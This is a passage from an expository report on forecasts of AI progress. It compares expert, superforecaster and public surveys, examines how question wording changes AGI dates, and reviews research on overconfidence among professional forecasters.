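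LEAP's expert and public panelists also disagreed about some of AI's effects. Among experts, 58.3% thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public thought it would make people worse at them. But about two-thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful personal relationships.

The public is more negative about AI than experts are, but gives a lower probability of disaster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panelists' estimates of the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts' estimate is compatible with their optimism, because people who expect AI to run hospitals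 and power grids have more reason to expect both large benefits and an eventual serious accident than people who expect it to spread slowly.

Much of the public's unhappiness with AI is about things other than timelines. Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly seven in ten Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. "Too quickly" is a judgment about how fast AI should advance, so it tells us little about when people expect particular advances. A parent who thinks AI is a decade away from doing eight-hour software tasks may still feel that it has reached their child's school too soon. In the AIMS survey, 62.9% of respondents supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans, and the median forecast in the same sample put AGI two years away.

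### Disagreement within each group

The expert and public medians can be far apart while the two sets of forecasts largely overlap. Murphy and colleagues measure this with a statistic called Cliff's delta, which compares every expert's forecast with every public forecast:

δ = (share of pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher) − (share in which the public forecast is higher)

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to be higher, and 1 means that every expert is above every member of the public. Across the forecasts with a clear direction, the delta is 0.16, with experts expecting faster progress. If experts and members of the public were paired at random, the expert would expect faster progress in (1 + 0.16)/2 = 58% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. For driverless trips in 2030, the delta is 0.26, or 63% of pairs. It would be hard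 to guess from a person's forecast alone whether they were an expert.

Expert and public forecasts for driverless cars overlapped. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the middle half of experts expected between 10% and 40%. The public's median was 12%, and the middle half of the public expected between 5% and 29%. So at least a quarter of the public expected a higher share than the median expert did, and at least a quarter of experts expected a lower share than the public's median.

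Experts and the public differ more in their high estimates than in their low ones. Panelists thought their low estimate had a 25% chance of being too high and their high estimate had a 25% chance of being too low. For driverless trips in 2030, the median low estimates were 8% for experts and 5% for the public, and the median high estimates were 35% and 20%. For AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the delta likewise rises from 0.12 for the low estimates to 0.37 for the high ones. Much of the disagreement is about whether very fast progress is a realistic possibility.

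Experts also disagree sharply among themselves. The lowest quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 10% or less of new drug sales in 2040, while the highest quarter expected 50% or more. One expert wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Profession explains very little of this disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But these subgroups are small, so the tests could have missed modest differences.

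Superforecasters also look much closer to experts than the public does partly because of sample size. They were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of forecasts, compared with 9% for the public. But there were only 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and a larger sample makes a small difference easier to detect. Cliff's delta, which does not grow with sample size, was 0.098 between experts and superforecasters. By this measure the public was further from the experts, but not dramatically.

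The uncertainty people expressed in their own answers made up 37% of the total variation in the public's forecasts, compared with 49% in the experts'. On driverless cars, the typical expert gave a range of 8% to 35%, while the typical member of the public gave a range of 5% to 20%. Once the questions resolve, researchers will be able to check whether the public's narrower ranges are also overprecise.

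The size of the gap also depends on who represents the experts, and it would be much wider if the public were compared with the leaders of AI companies rather than with LEAP's panel. Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with these leaders, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert on the panel expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, which is slower than the recent trend.

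Economic forecasts also vary more within groups than between them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of about 2.5% a year. To find out why individual experts differed, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and then for economic forecasts under each scenario. Experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Two economists with the same AI timeline could therefore expect very different levels of employment in 2050.

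Economists and the public disagreed more clearly about what governments should do. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three.

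## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Two people who give different dates for AGI may be answering different questions. If one says 2035 and means AI that can do office work, and the other says 2060 and means AI that can do all work, including plumbing, both could be right. They disagree about the future only if their dates still differ when they use the same definition. In surveys, a small change in wording can move AI researchers' answers by decades.

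### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked 1,714 researchers about HLMI, the point when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

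Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers assigned them at random, so a difference between the two groups is very unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys. The essay *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* lists the dates as 2061 and 2136 in the 2016 survey, and 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should then be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year:

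P(full automation by year *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by year *t*)

Researchers instead rated high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as more likely than full automation. Among those who gave a probability for 20 years ahead, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some researchers may have allowed for a catastrophe when they answered the question about full automation of labor. The essay expresses doubt that many respondents read the wording so closely. The phrase "full automation of labor" may also have made people think of adoption, despite the instructions. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi suggests that the gap would make sense if researchers expected humans to keep AI out of at least one job. Some may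 also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but only mental work when they read "tasks".

The examples people saw first may also have mattered. Before the question about full automation, the occupations group estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Most of the HLMI group had considered a few specific tasks, such as folding laundry. Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than any task on the list, so the occupations group had harder examples in mind. The essay proposes checking whether researchers who happened to get easier tasks gave earlier dates for HLMI. Its best guess is only that the gap has something to do with what people took "task" to mean. It suggests they may have thought of tasks as narrow and well specified,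 which would leave out much of what a manager or a scientist does.

A writer who wants to report when researchers expect human-level AI can therefore choose between 2047 (the HLMI result) and 2116, and most choose 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two results. Six gave only the HLMI result, and one gave both.

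### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents named years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format), and the other half gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years format). Someone with a clear forecast in mind should describe the same curve either way. Adamczewski published the median raw answers:

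| What the researcher had to estimate | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving typically named a date 20 years away. Those asked for probabilities typically gave 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got a 50% date of about 2040 (17 years away) from the first format and about 2057 (34 years away) from the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight.

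The effect is just as clear for a single job. Researchers who were asked about 2043 gave a median 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by then. Other researchers were asked to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and averaging the two doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

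Another weakness of the 2116 date is that the curve beyond 50 years comes from the fitting method. Nobody who answered in the fixed-years format gave a probability for anything further ahead, and the median for full automation at 50 years was only 10%.

Trends over time are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. Even the question format that produced the later HLMI date in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 survey, and its subtitle ends "sooner than we thought". The 2023 dates are therefore a poor guide to what researchers expect now, but they are still good evidence of how much wording matters.

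### One date from two questions

Adamczewski argues that the two wordings are versions of one question and that analysts should pool the answers. When he weights the answers about tasks and occupations equally, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Adamczewski also changed how the individual forecasts are combined. Averaging the years that people name doesn't work because a few give enormous numbers, which put the average time until a 50% chance of full automation at about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues avoid this by averaging everyone's probability for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median probability. Suppose five researchers give the chance of full automation by 2500 as 100%, 100%, 100%, 5% and 0%. The average is 61% and the median is 100%. With averaging, a minority of firm doubters can keep the combined probability low for centuries,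 and the averaged curve for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The choice barely changes the year in which each curve reaches 50%, so the date of 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the questions.

Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average. If "task" and "occupation" meant different things to respondents, the pooled date of 2073 combines forecasts of two different events. The main advantage of pooling is that it stops writers from picking whichever date they prefer.

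Adamczewski's more useful change was to show how widely individual answers vary. A quarter of the pooled forecasts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Researchers don't seem to realise how wide this range is. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot". But some of the spread comes from the wording, since the pool combines four versions of the question. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

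### Dates that assume AGI will arrive

Some of the difference between published dates comes from an assumption that people leave out when they repeat the dates. The LEAP experts' median of 2050, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026, is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the 2050 date excludes the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

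Multiplying two probabilities gives the unconditional chance for any year:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, given that it arrives before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

Someone might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057, about seven years later than their conditional median. The shift is larger for someone who gives AGI only a 50% chance this century. With the same conditional dates, their overall chance is 25% by 2050 and doesn't reach 50% until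 the century ends.

This calculation is exact for one person but only approximate for a panel, because the median of the products can differ from the product of the medians. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 100%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 30%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chances for 2050 are then 30%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 30%, but multiplying the medians gives 40%. Multiplying the medians would give the right answer if the panelists who most doubted AGI also expected it latest.

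The HLMI date of 2047 is conditional too. Respondents had to assume that science would not suffer a major disruption, and the fitted curves assigned no probability to HLMI never arriving. If a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on that assumption, but also sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent it, the overall chance is 45%.

### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

Even a survey's organisers can misdescribe what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panelists to predict what share of the panel would pick rapid AI progress by 2030, rather than the slow or moderate scenario, as the best match to reality. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post announcing the panel's first results, said instead that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. The institute's report contained a similar sentence.

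Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, compared this to an election. If a forecast gives Joe Biden 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, rather than 55%.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out three questions that the institute had run together. One is how likely rapid progress is. Another is how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice. The one that panelists actually received was what share of the panel would choose it. Even a careful expert would give three different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. If the expert expects 85%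 of panelists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, the best prediction of the share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

Under these assumptions, the reverse calculation implies that an expert who predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" believed rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. But an expert who misread the question and gave their own probability would have meant a 23% chance. One panelist, a superforecaster, admitted to misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too, since the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. Nobody can now tell which experts misread it. The wording also undermines the comparison with the public, whose average answer was 26%, because members of the public may have expected the panel to be more easily impressed.

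By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both texts. The report now describes the result as the share of panelists who will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question, arguing that predictions of what a panel will say can be scored and rewarded, while a private belief about "rapid progress" can't. titotal agreed this was a good reason to include such questions, but recommended also asking people directly how likely they think each scenario is. The error affected one of 18 questions, and titotal agreed that it did not overturn the report's other findings.

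Bouchard originally objected that calling the slow scenario "slow" could push people's answers upwards. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. No scenario described less progress, so a panelist who expected AI to stall would have had to count that future as "slow". Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best matching" covers futures outside the three descriptions, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

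Bouchard also cited a more extreme wording effect, from an earlier survey by the same institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. When the question used a "1 in X" format and gave examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Murphy considers this a problem with measuring very small probabilities, not with the phrasing of questions in general. If so, it matters more for a sceptic's estimate of AGI by next year than for a forecast of AGI by 2050.

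### Robots, cost, adoption and who decides

Definitions of human-level AI differ on at least four points, and each can move a date by years.

| Definition | Does it include physical work? | Cost limit | Must the system be in use? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Yes, every task | Cheaper than human workers | No, it only has to be feasible | Nobody specified |
| HLMI, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Only as far as "most human professions" need it | None | It has to exist | Nobody specified |
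| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | No | Up to five times the cost of human labour | It has to be on sale | A majority of the panel |

Three forecasters who correctly foresee the same events could give three different dates, depending on how the question is worded. Suppose that in 2034 a company builds a system that outperforms leading professionals at all desk work. It costs three times as much to run as a human employee, and the company keeps it for internal use. The system isn't AGI by the panel's definition, because nobody can buy it. If the company starts selling it in 2035, it qualifies, provided that most panelists agree. It still isn't HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because it costs more than people do and can't do physical work such as repairing a roof. That milestone might take another decade of work on robots.

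The two definitions of HLMI are especially easy to confuse. The older one, from Müller and Bostrom's survey, requires a machine to do most professions at least as well as a typical human. That is much easier to meet than the other definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues use the older definition when they describe the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey. A reader would conclude that researchers expected machines to match typical workers in most jobs by 2047, when the question was about machines that surpass all workers at every task.

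### Asking both sides the same question

To test whether two groups really disagree, researchers can ask both the same question, with a threshold, a date and a source that will settle it. LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks comes close to this, and the public's median answer was still seven years later than the experts'. Wording can't explain that difference unless the two groups understood the question differently.

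For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions of US adults and staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Some of this gap may come from different ideas of what counts as Nobel-level, since the only agreed test is the prize itself. But only a very large difference in standards could explain the full 52 percentage points, so much of the disagreement is probably about what AI will be able to do.

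They also found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. This result is harder to interpret because, although the wording was the same, each person was answering about their own job. A programmer at an AI company does very different work from a nurse, so they could both be right. To find out whether they disagree, a researcher would have to ask them both about the same job, such as nursing, and decide beforehand what would count as doing 80% of it.

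## Overconfidence and what studies of expert forecasters found

People who disagree about timelines often call each other overconfident. The word covers several errors, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others. A forecaster can also consistently predict dates that are too early or too late without being overconfident.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy found that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your answer is right, and it produces ranges that are too narrow or probabilities too near 0% or 100%. About 64% of the empirical studies they reviewed examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

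| Kind | On a ten-question quiz | In a dispute about timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | A student thinks she got five right but got three | A forecaster believes that most of their past AI predictions came true, when most did not |
| Overplacement | A student thinks she came top, but half the class beat her | A researcher trusts their own date over their colleagues' dates, though their record is no better |
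| Overprecision | 100 students are each 90% sure they scored below five, but 20 scored more than five | A forecaster's 90% ranges for AI milestones contain the outcome only half the time |

The students in the last row were too sure that they had done badly, so people can be overprecise without having a high opinion of themselves. A sceptic who gives AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2040 may be as overprecise as an enthusiast who gives it 99.9%.

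Many experiments can't separate overestimation from overprecision. In a typical one, people answer a question such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. Anyone who is too sure has both overestimated their performance on that question and been too certain of their answer. Yes-or-no questions about AI have the same limitation. Questions that ask for a range are more useful because they show how wide a forecaster's uncertainty is and where it is centred.

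Moore and Healy also explain why overestimation and overplacement tend to appear on different tasks. On hard tasks people overestimate their own results but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. After a quiz, people have an imperfect sense of how they did, which they combine with what they expected beforehand:

estimated score = *w* × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − *w*) × (score it felt like)

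The weight *w* that people give their prior expectation lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when they have less information. Suppose someone expected to score 5, but the quiz was so hard that it felt like a 1. With a weight of 0.25, they estimate their own score at 2. They know less about how other people did, so they use a weight of 0.5 for them and estimate 3. If everyone scored 1, this person has overestimated their own score and still thinks they did worse than average, and they can make both errors without being vain.

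Forecasting AGI is extremely hard. If the theory carries over from quizzes, forecasters will overrate their own accuracy (overestimation) but not necessarily their accuracy compared with other people's (overplacement). Generalising about individuals is risky, though. Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence when forecasting baseball, solving abstract puzzles and guessing weights, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks. Overprecision, or excessive certainty in one's answers, might be stable, depending on how researchers measure it. A professor who overrates their own papers may therefore still have a reasonable view of when AGI will arrive.

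### Being wrong in one direction

Directional error means missing repeatedly on the same side, for example by always expecting slower progress than occurs. Suppose two forecasters, Mei and Pavel, predict ten AI test scores for the end of next year, giving an 80% range and a central estimate for each.

Mei's ranges are 40 points wide, and eight of the ten scores fall inside them, which is the expected number. But nine of the ten scores are higher than her central figure. If her central figures were as likely to be too high as too low, nine or more scores would exceed them only about 1% of the time. She underestimates progress, but she isn't overconfident, because her ranges are wide enough to allow for her errors.

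Pavel's ranges are only six points wide. Three scores fall inside them, four are above and three are below. His errors average about zero, so he doesn't tend to guess too high or too low, but he is badly overprecise.

A critic who says that experts have underestimated AI is accusing them of Mei's error. Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated 18 months of AI progress, which shows that their forecasts erred in one direction but doesn't by itself show that anyone's ranges were too narrow. The remedies also differ. Pavel should widen his ranges, but Mei should move her forecasts up, because she would still underestimate progress if she only widened hers.

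### What expertise adds to a range

An expert's 90% range is not necessarily more likely than a novice's to contain the truth, even though the expert should know more. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested this with 92 students at the University of California San Diego and 43 IT professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for the answers to 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry. Each group was therefore expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not easily explain the results. Participants were told to expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss the correct answer.

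They missed far more than that.

| Share of 90% ranges that contained the answer | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Questions about quantities | 43% | 36% |

The difference on the percentage questions was too small to be reliable. The experts did know more, and McKenzie and colleagues could see why this barely helped. A range contains the truth when

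|truth − midpoint| ≤ width / 2

On the percentage questions, the midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth than the students', but the experts' ranges were also narrower. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so both groups' ranges contained the right answer about equally often. On the quantity questions, the experts' ranges weren't narrower, so their better midpoints gave them a modest advantage. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students simply struggled to give wide enough ranges for the IT industry, where the answers averaged more than 27 billion.

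McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students thought 75% of the experts' ranges and 48% of the novices' would contain the answer. Their prediction was nearly right for the novices but far too high for the experts.

If the same pattern holds for timelines, an AI researcher's central date could be better than an amateur's while the range around it is just as unreliable. However, the experiment tested knowledge of existing facts and asked for judgments that the experts didn't make in their jobs. Unlike those experts, LEAP's experts had a wider typical range than the public on driverless cars, so their knowledge hasn't obviously made them more precise.

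McKenzie and colleagues' review found mixed results in studies of professionals working closer to their usual tasks. When people in advertising, oil and money management gave 90% and 95% ranges in their own fields, the ranges typically contained the answer 40–60% of the time. Exchange-rate experts made better predictions than novices did, but their 90% ranges were no more reliable. Auditors did much better. Their 98% ranges for account balances contained the correct value 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. But the auditors had first received detailed training in giving probabilities, so it is unclear whether their profession or the training explains their better results.

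There is also a dispute about what a narrow range means. Yaniv and Foster argue in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that people who give estimates try to be useful as well as right. Suppose one agent says a house will sell for $480,000 to $520,000, another says $200,000 to $800,000, and it sells for $525,000. Only the second range contains the price, but many sellers would rather have heard the first. A researcher who says "2030 to 2035" in an interview may also be trying to be helpful, and might accept, if asked, that the range has quite a high chance of being wrong.

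This explanation implies that people adjust their ranges too little to the level of confidence a researcher asks for, so their ranges should be too narrow at 90% and possibly too wide at much lower levels. The discussion under *The case for overconfidence is overstated* mentions unpublished experiments in which people's 20% ranges were too wide, but this is second-hand. Someone who plans around a 90% range that contains the true answer only half the time will be surprised just as often, whatever the forecaster meant by it.

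### Finance chiefs and economists

The largest studies of professionals concern economic forecasts, where outcomes arrive within a year or two and everyone agrees what they were.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports a quarterly survey of senior US finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, that ran from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive forecast the S&P 500 share index's return over the next year, giving an expected return, a low figure they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the low and high figures 80% of the time. It did so in 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts, and in only 59% even in the calmest quarters.

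This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of forecasts, because they cover only about ten years of one stock market, and a crash can make nearly everybody's range wrong at once. Ben-David and colleagues also compared the width of the executives' ranges with the spread of actual one-year returns, which depends less on the years they studied. The executives' average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual returns was 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that.

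Those two widths nearly explain the hit rate. If returns follow a normal curve with that spread, a 14.5-point range centered on the average would contain the outcome about a third of the time. The executives could therefore have done this badly without being too optimistic or too pessimistic on average. In turbulent markets, they lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and they were most overprecise in the most uncertain periods.

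Only 5–8% of the executives replied to a typical survey, which could bias the hit rate if overprecise people are more likely to reply. A separate study of Japanese chief executives, using 50 years of surveys, found similar overprecision. Institutional Investor's *CFOs Think They Know More Than They Do* describes follow-up research in which finance chiefs were even more overconfident than in the original study, though they learned somewhat from their mistakes.

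Executives who were overprecise about the stock market were also overprecise about their own firms' projects, which bears on forecasts by the leaders of AI companies. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a theory that competition for top jobs favours overconfident managers, because those who take big risks either reach the top or get fired, while cautious ones end up in the middle. If so, an AI company's chief executive may be more overprecise than its researchers, regardless of any wish to impress investors. That would make chief executives' ranges too narrow, but it wouldn't show whether their dates are too early.

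The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters make predictions for a living and regularly see how they turned out. Since 1968, the survey has asked them to assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, such as growth of 1–2% or 2–3%. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 of these forecasts for *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). On average, the economists were 53% confident they had picked the right range but were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only about two-thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024).

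The economists resembled Pavel more than Mei. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports little evidence of optimistic bias in the forecasts. More experienced economists were right more often, but they were also more confident, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy remained.

How far ahead the economists were looking seems to matter a great deal. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took the same survey's forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. He compared the size of the economists' errors with the uncertainty they had expressed:

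ratio = (forecast error)² / (variance of the forecaster's own probabilities)

The average ratio should be 1, but for forecasts one to two years ahead it was between 2 and 4. Because the ratio uses squared errors, a ratio of 4 means the typical error was twice as large as the forecaster had allowed for. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the average was below 1, so the economists were slightly more accurate than they thought.

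These short-range results are more favourable to forecasters than Campbell and Moore's. Part of the reason may be that Campbell and Moore scored only the range each economist thought most likely, while Del Negro measured the spread of the whole forecast. Del Negro's long-range estimates are also imprecise, and the inflation results are compatible with perfect calibration however far ahead the forecast. Economists also differ widely in their confidence. For next year's growth, the most confident economists' forecasts had a standard deviation below one percentage point, while those of the least confident often had one above two.

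If overprecision is greater in forecasts that look further ahead, that is another reason not to judge someone's range for AGI by their short-term record. But the trend Del Negro found can't be extrapolated from two years to 20. The finance chiefs' ten-year forecasts were also overprecise, but less so than their one-year forecasts, the opposite of what his results would suggest.

Experts can also be less accurate than the public when conditions change. *Trust the Experts?* (Goodspeed, 2022) compared professional and consumer forecasts of US inflation. The average professional forecast was generally more accurate when inflation was low and stable, but the average consumer forecast was more accurate when inflation was high or moving from one regime to another. This finding gives less reason to trust public forecasts about AI, even if AI breaks with past trends, because consumers see prices every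 week but have no comparable source of information about what AI laboratories will build.

### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped identify the first superforecasters, ran the best-known study of expert forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over roughly two decades, they gave more than 80,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

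The average expert was roughly as accurate as someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better, and formal statistical models did better still. Experts were about as accurate outside their field as within it, though they easily beat a group of undergraduates who had read short briefings. Many were also too certain. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not.

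How the experts thought mattered more than what they believed. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs" and "foxes", terms he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs confidently explain most events with one big theory, while foxes draw on many ideas, notice exceptions and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated, though they still lost to the statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialism, perhaps because knowing more gave them more material to defend their theory.

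There are hedgehogs on both sides of the timelines dispute. One might believe that more computing power will solve every remaining problem, and another that systems trained on text can never really understand anything. Tetlock's results are a reason to distrust the certainty of both, but they aren't evidence for either side's timeline.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Have the Experts Been Weighed, Measured, and Found Wanting?* (2007), objects that Tetlock deliberately chose difficult questions. Tetlock wanted to avoid insulting experts with questions they would find silly, so he left out many that experts would have answered correctly and a random guesser would not. Caplan accepts that the experts were overconfident, but thinks comparing them with random guessing makes them look more ignorant than they are. Similarly, a test made up only of questions that divide AI researchers would leave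 out everything they know and agree on.

Others defend the hedgehogs by arguing that an expert who thinks missing a war is worse than raising a false alarm might deliberately overstate the chance of war. Tetlock adjusted the scores for such preferences, which narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but didn't close it. A harder problem is that he observed thinking styles rather than assigning them. Foxes may forecast better because of how they think, or good forecasters may be foxes for some other reason. Becoming more fox-like would improve a hedgehog's forecasts only if the first explanation is right.

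### Forecasts of technology

Energy technology is a closer comparison for AI than elections or wars are, because technology costs, unlike political events, often follow smooth curves. Another advantage is that analysts had recorded experts' probability ranges years before the outcomes.

Jing Meng and colleagues, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), compared two ways of forecasting what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. One was expert elicitation, in which analysts interview or survey specialists and record their probabilities. The other was to fit a simple model to past data. Some of the models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

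cost = (starting cost) × (total production / starting production)^(−*b*)

For example, if cost falls 20% per doubling, three doublings reduce it to about 51% of its starting level (0.8³). Other models used a version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. None of these models included engineering knowledge.

The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' narrow ranges look like overprecision.

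Expert and model forecasts also both overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy industry, driven by policies and by social and market forces. A model that extrapolates past trends can't predict such a change, so the experts' psychology can't fully explain why their forecasts of progress were too slow.

Six technologies is a small sample. Even if each had been equally likely to turn out cheaper or more expensive than forecast, there would have been an 11% chance of at least five turning out cheaper. The technologies were also related, because one climate policy can reduce the cost of several at once. Laura Diaz Anadon, the paper's senior author, says the analysis covers "a particular period of time" and correlated technologies, and that more research is needed. Still, the tendency seems to have lasted.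 *Clean technology cost projections* reports that recent studies still find many forecasts too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

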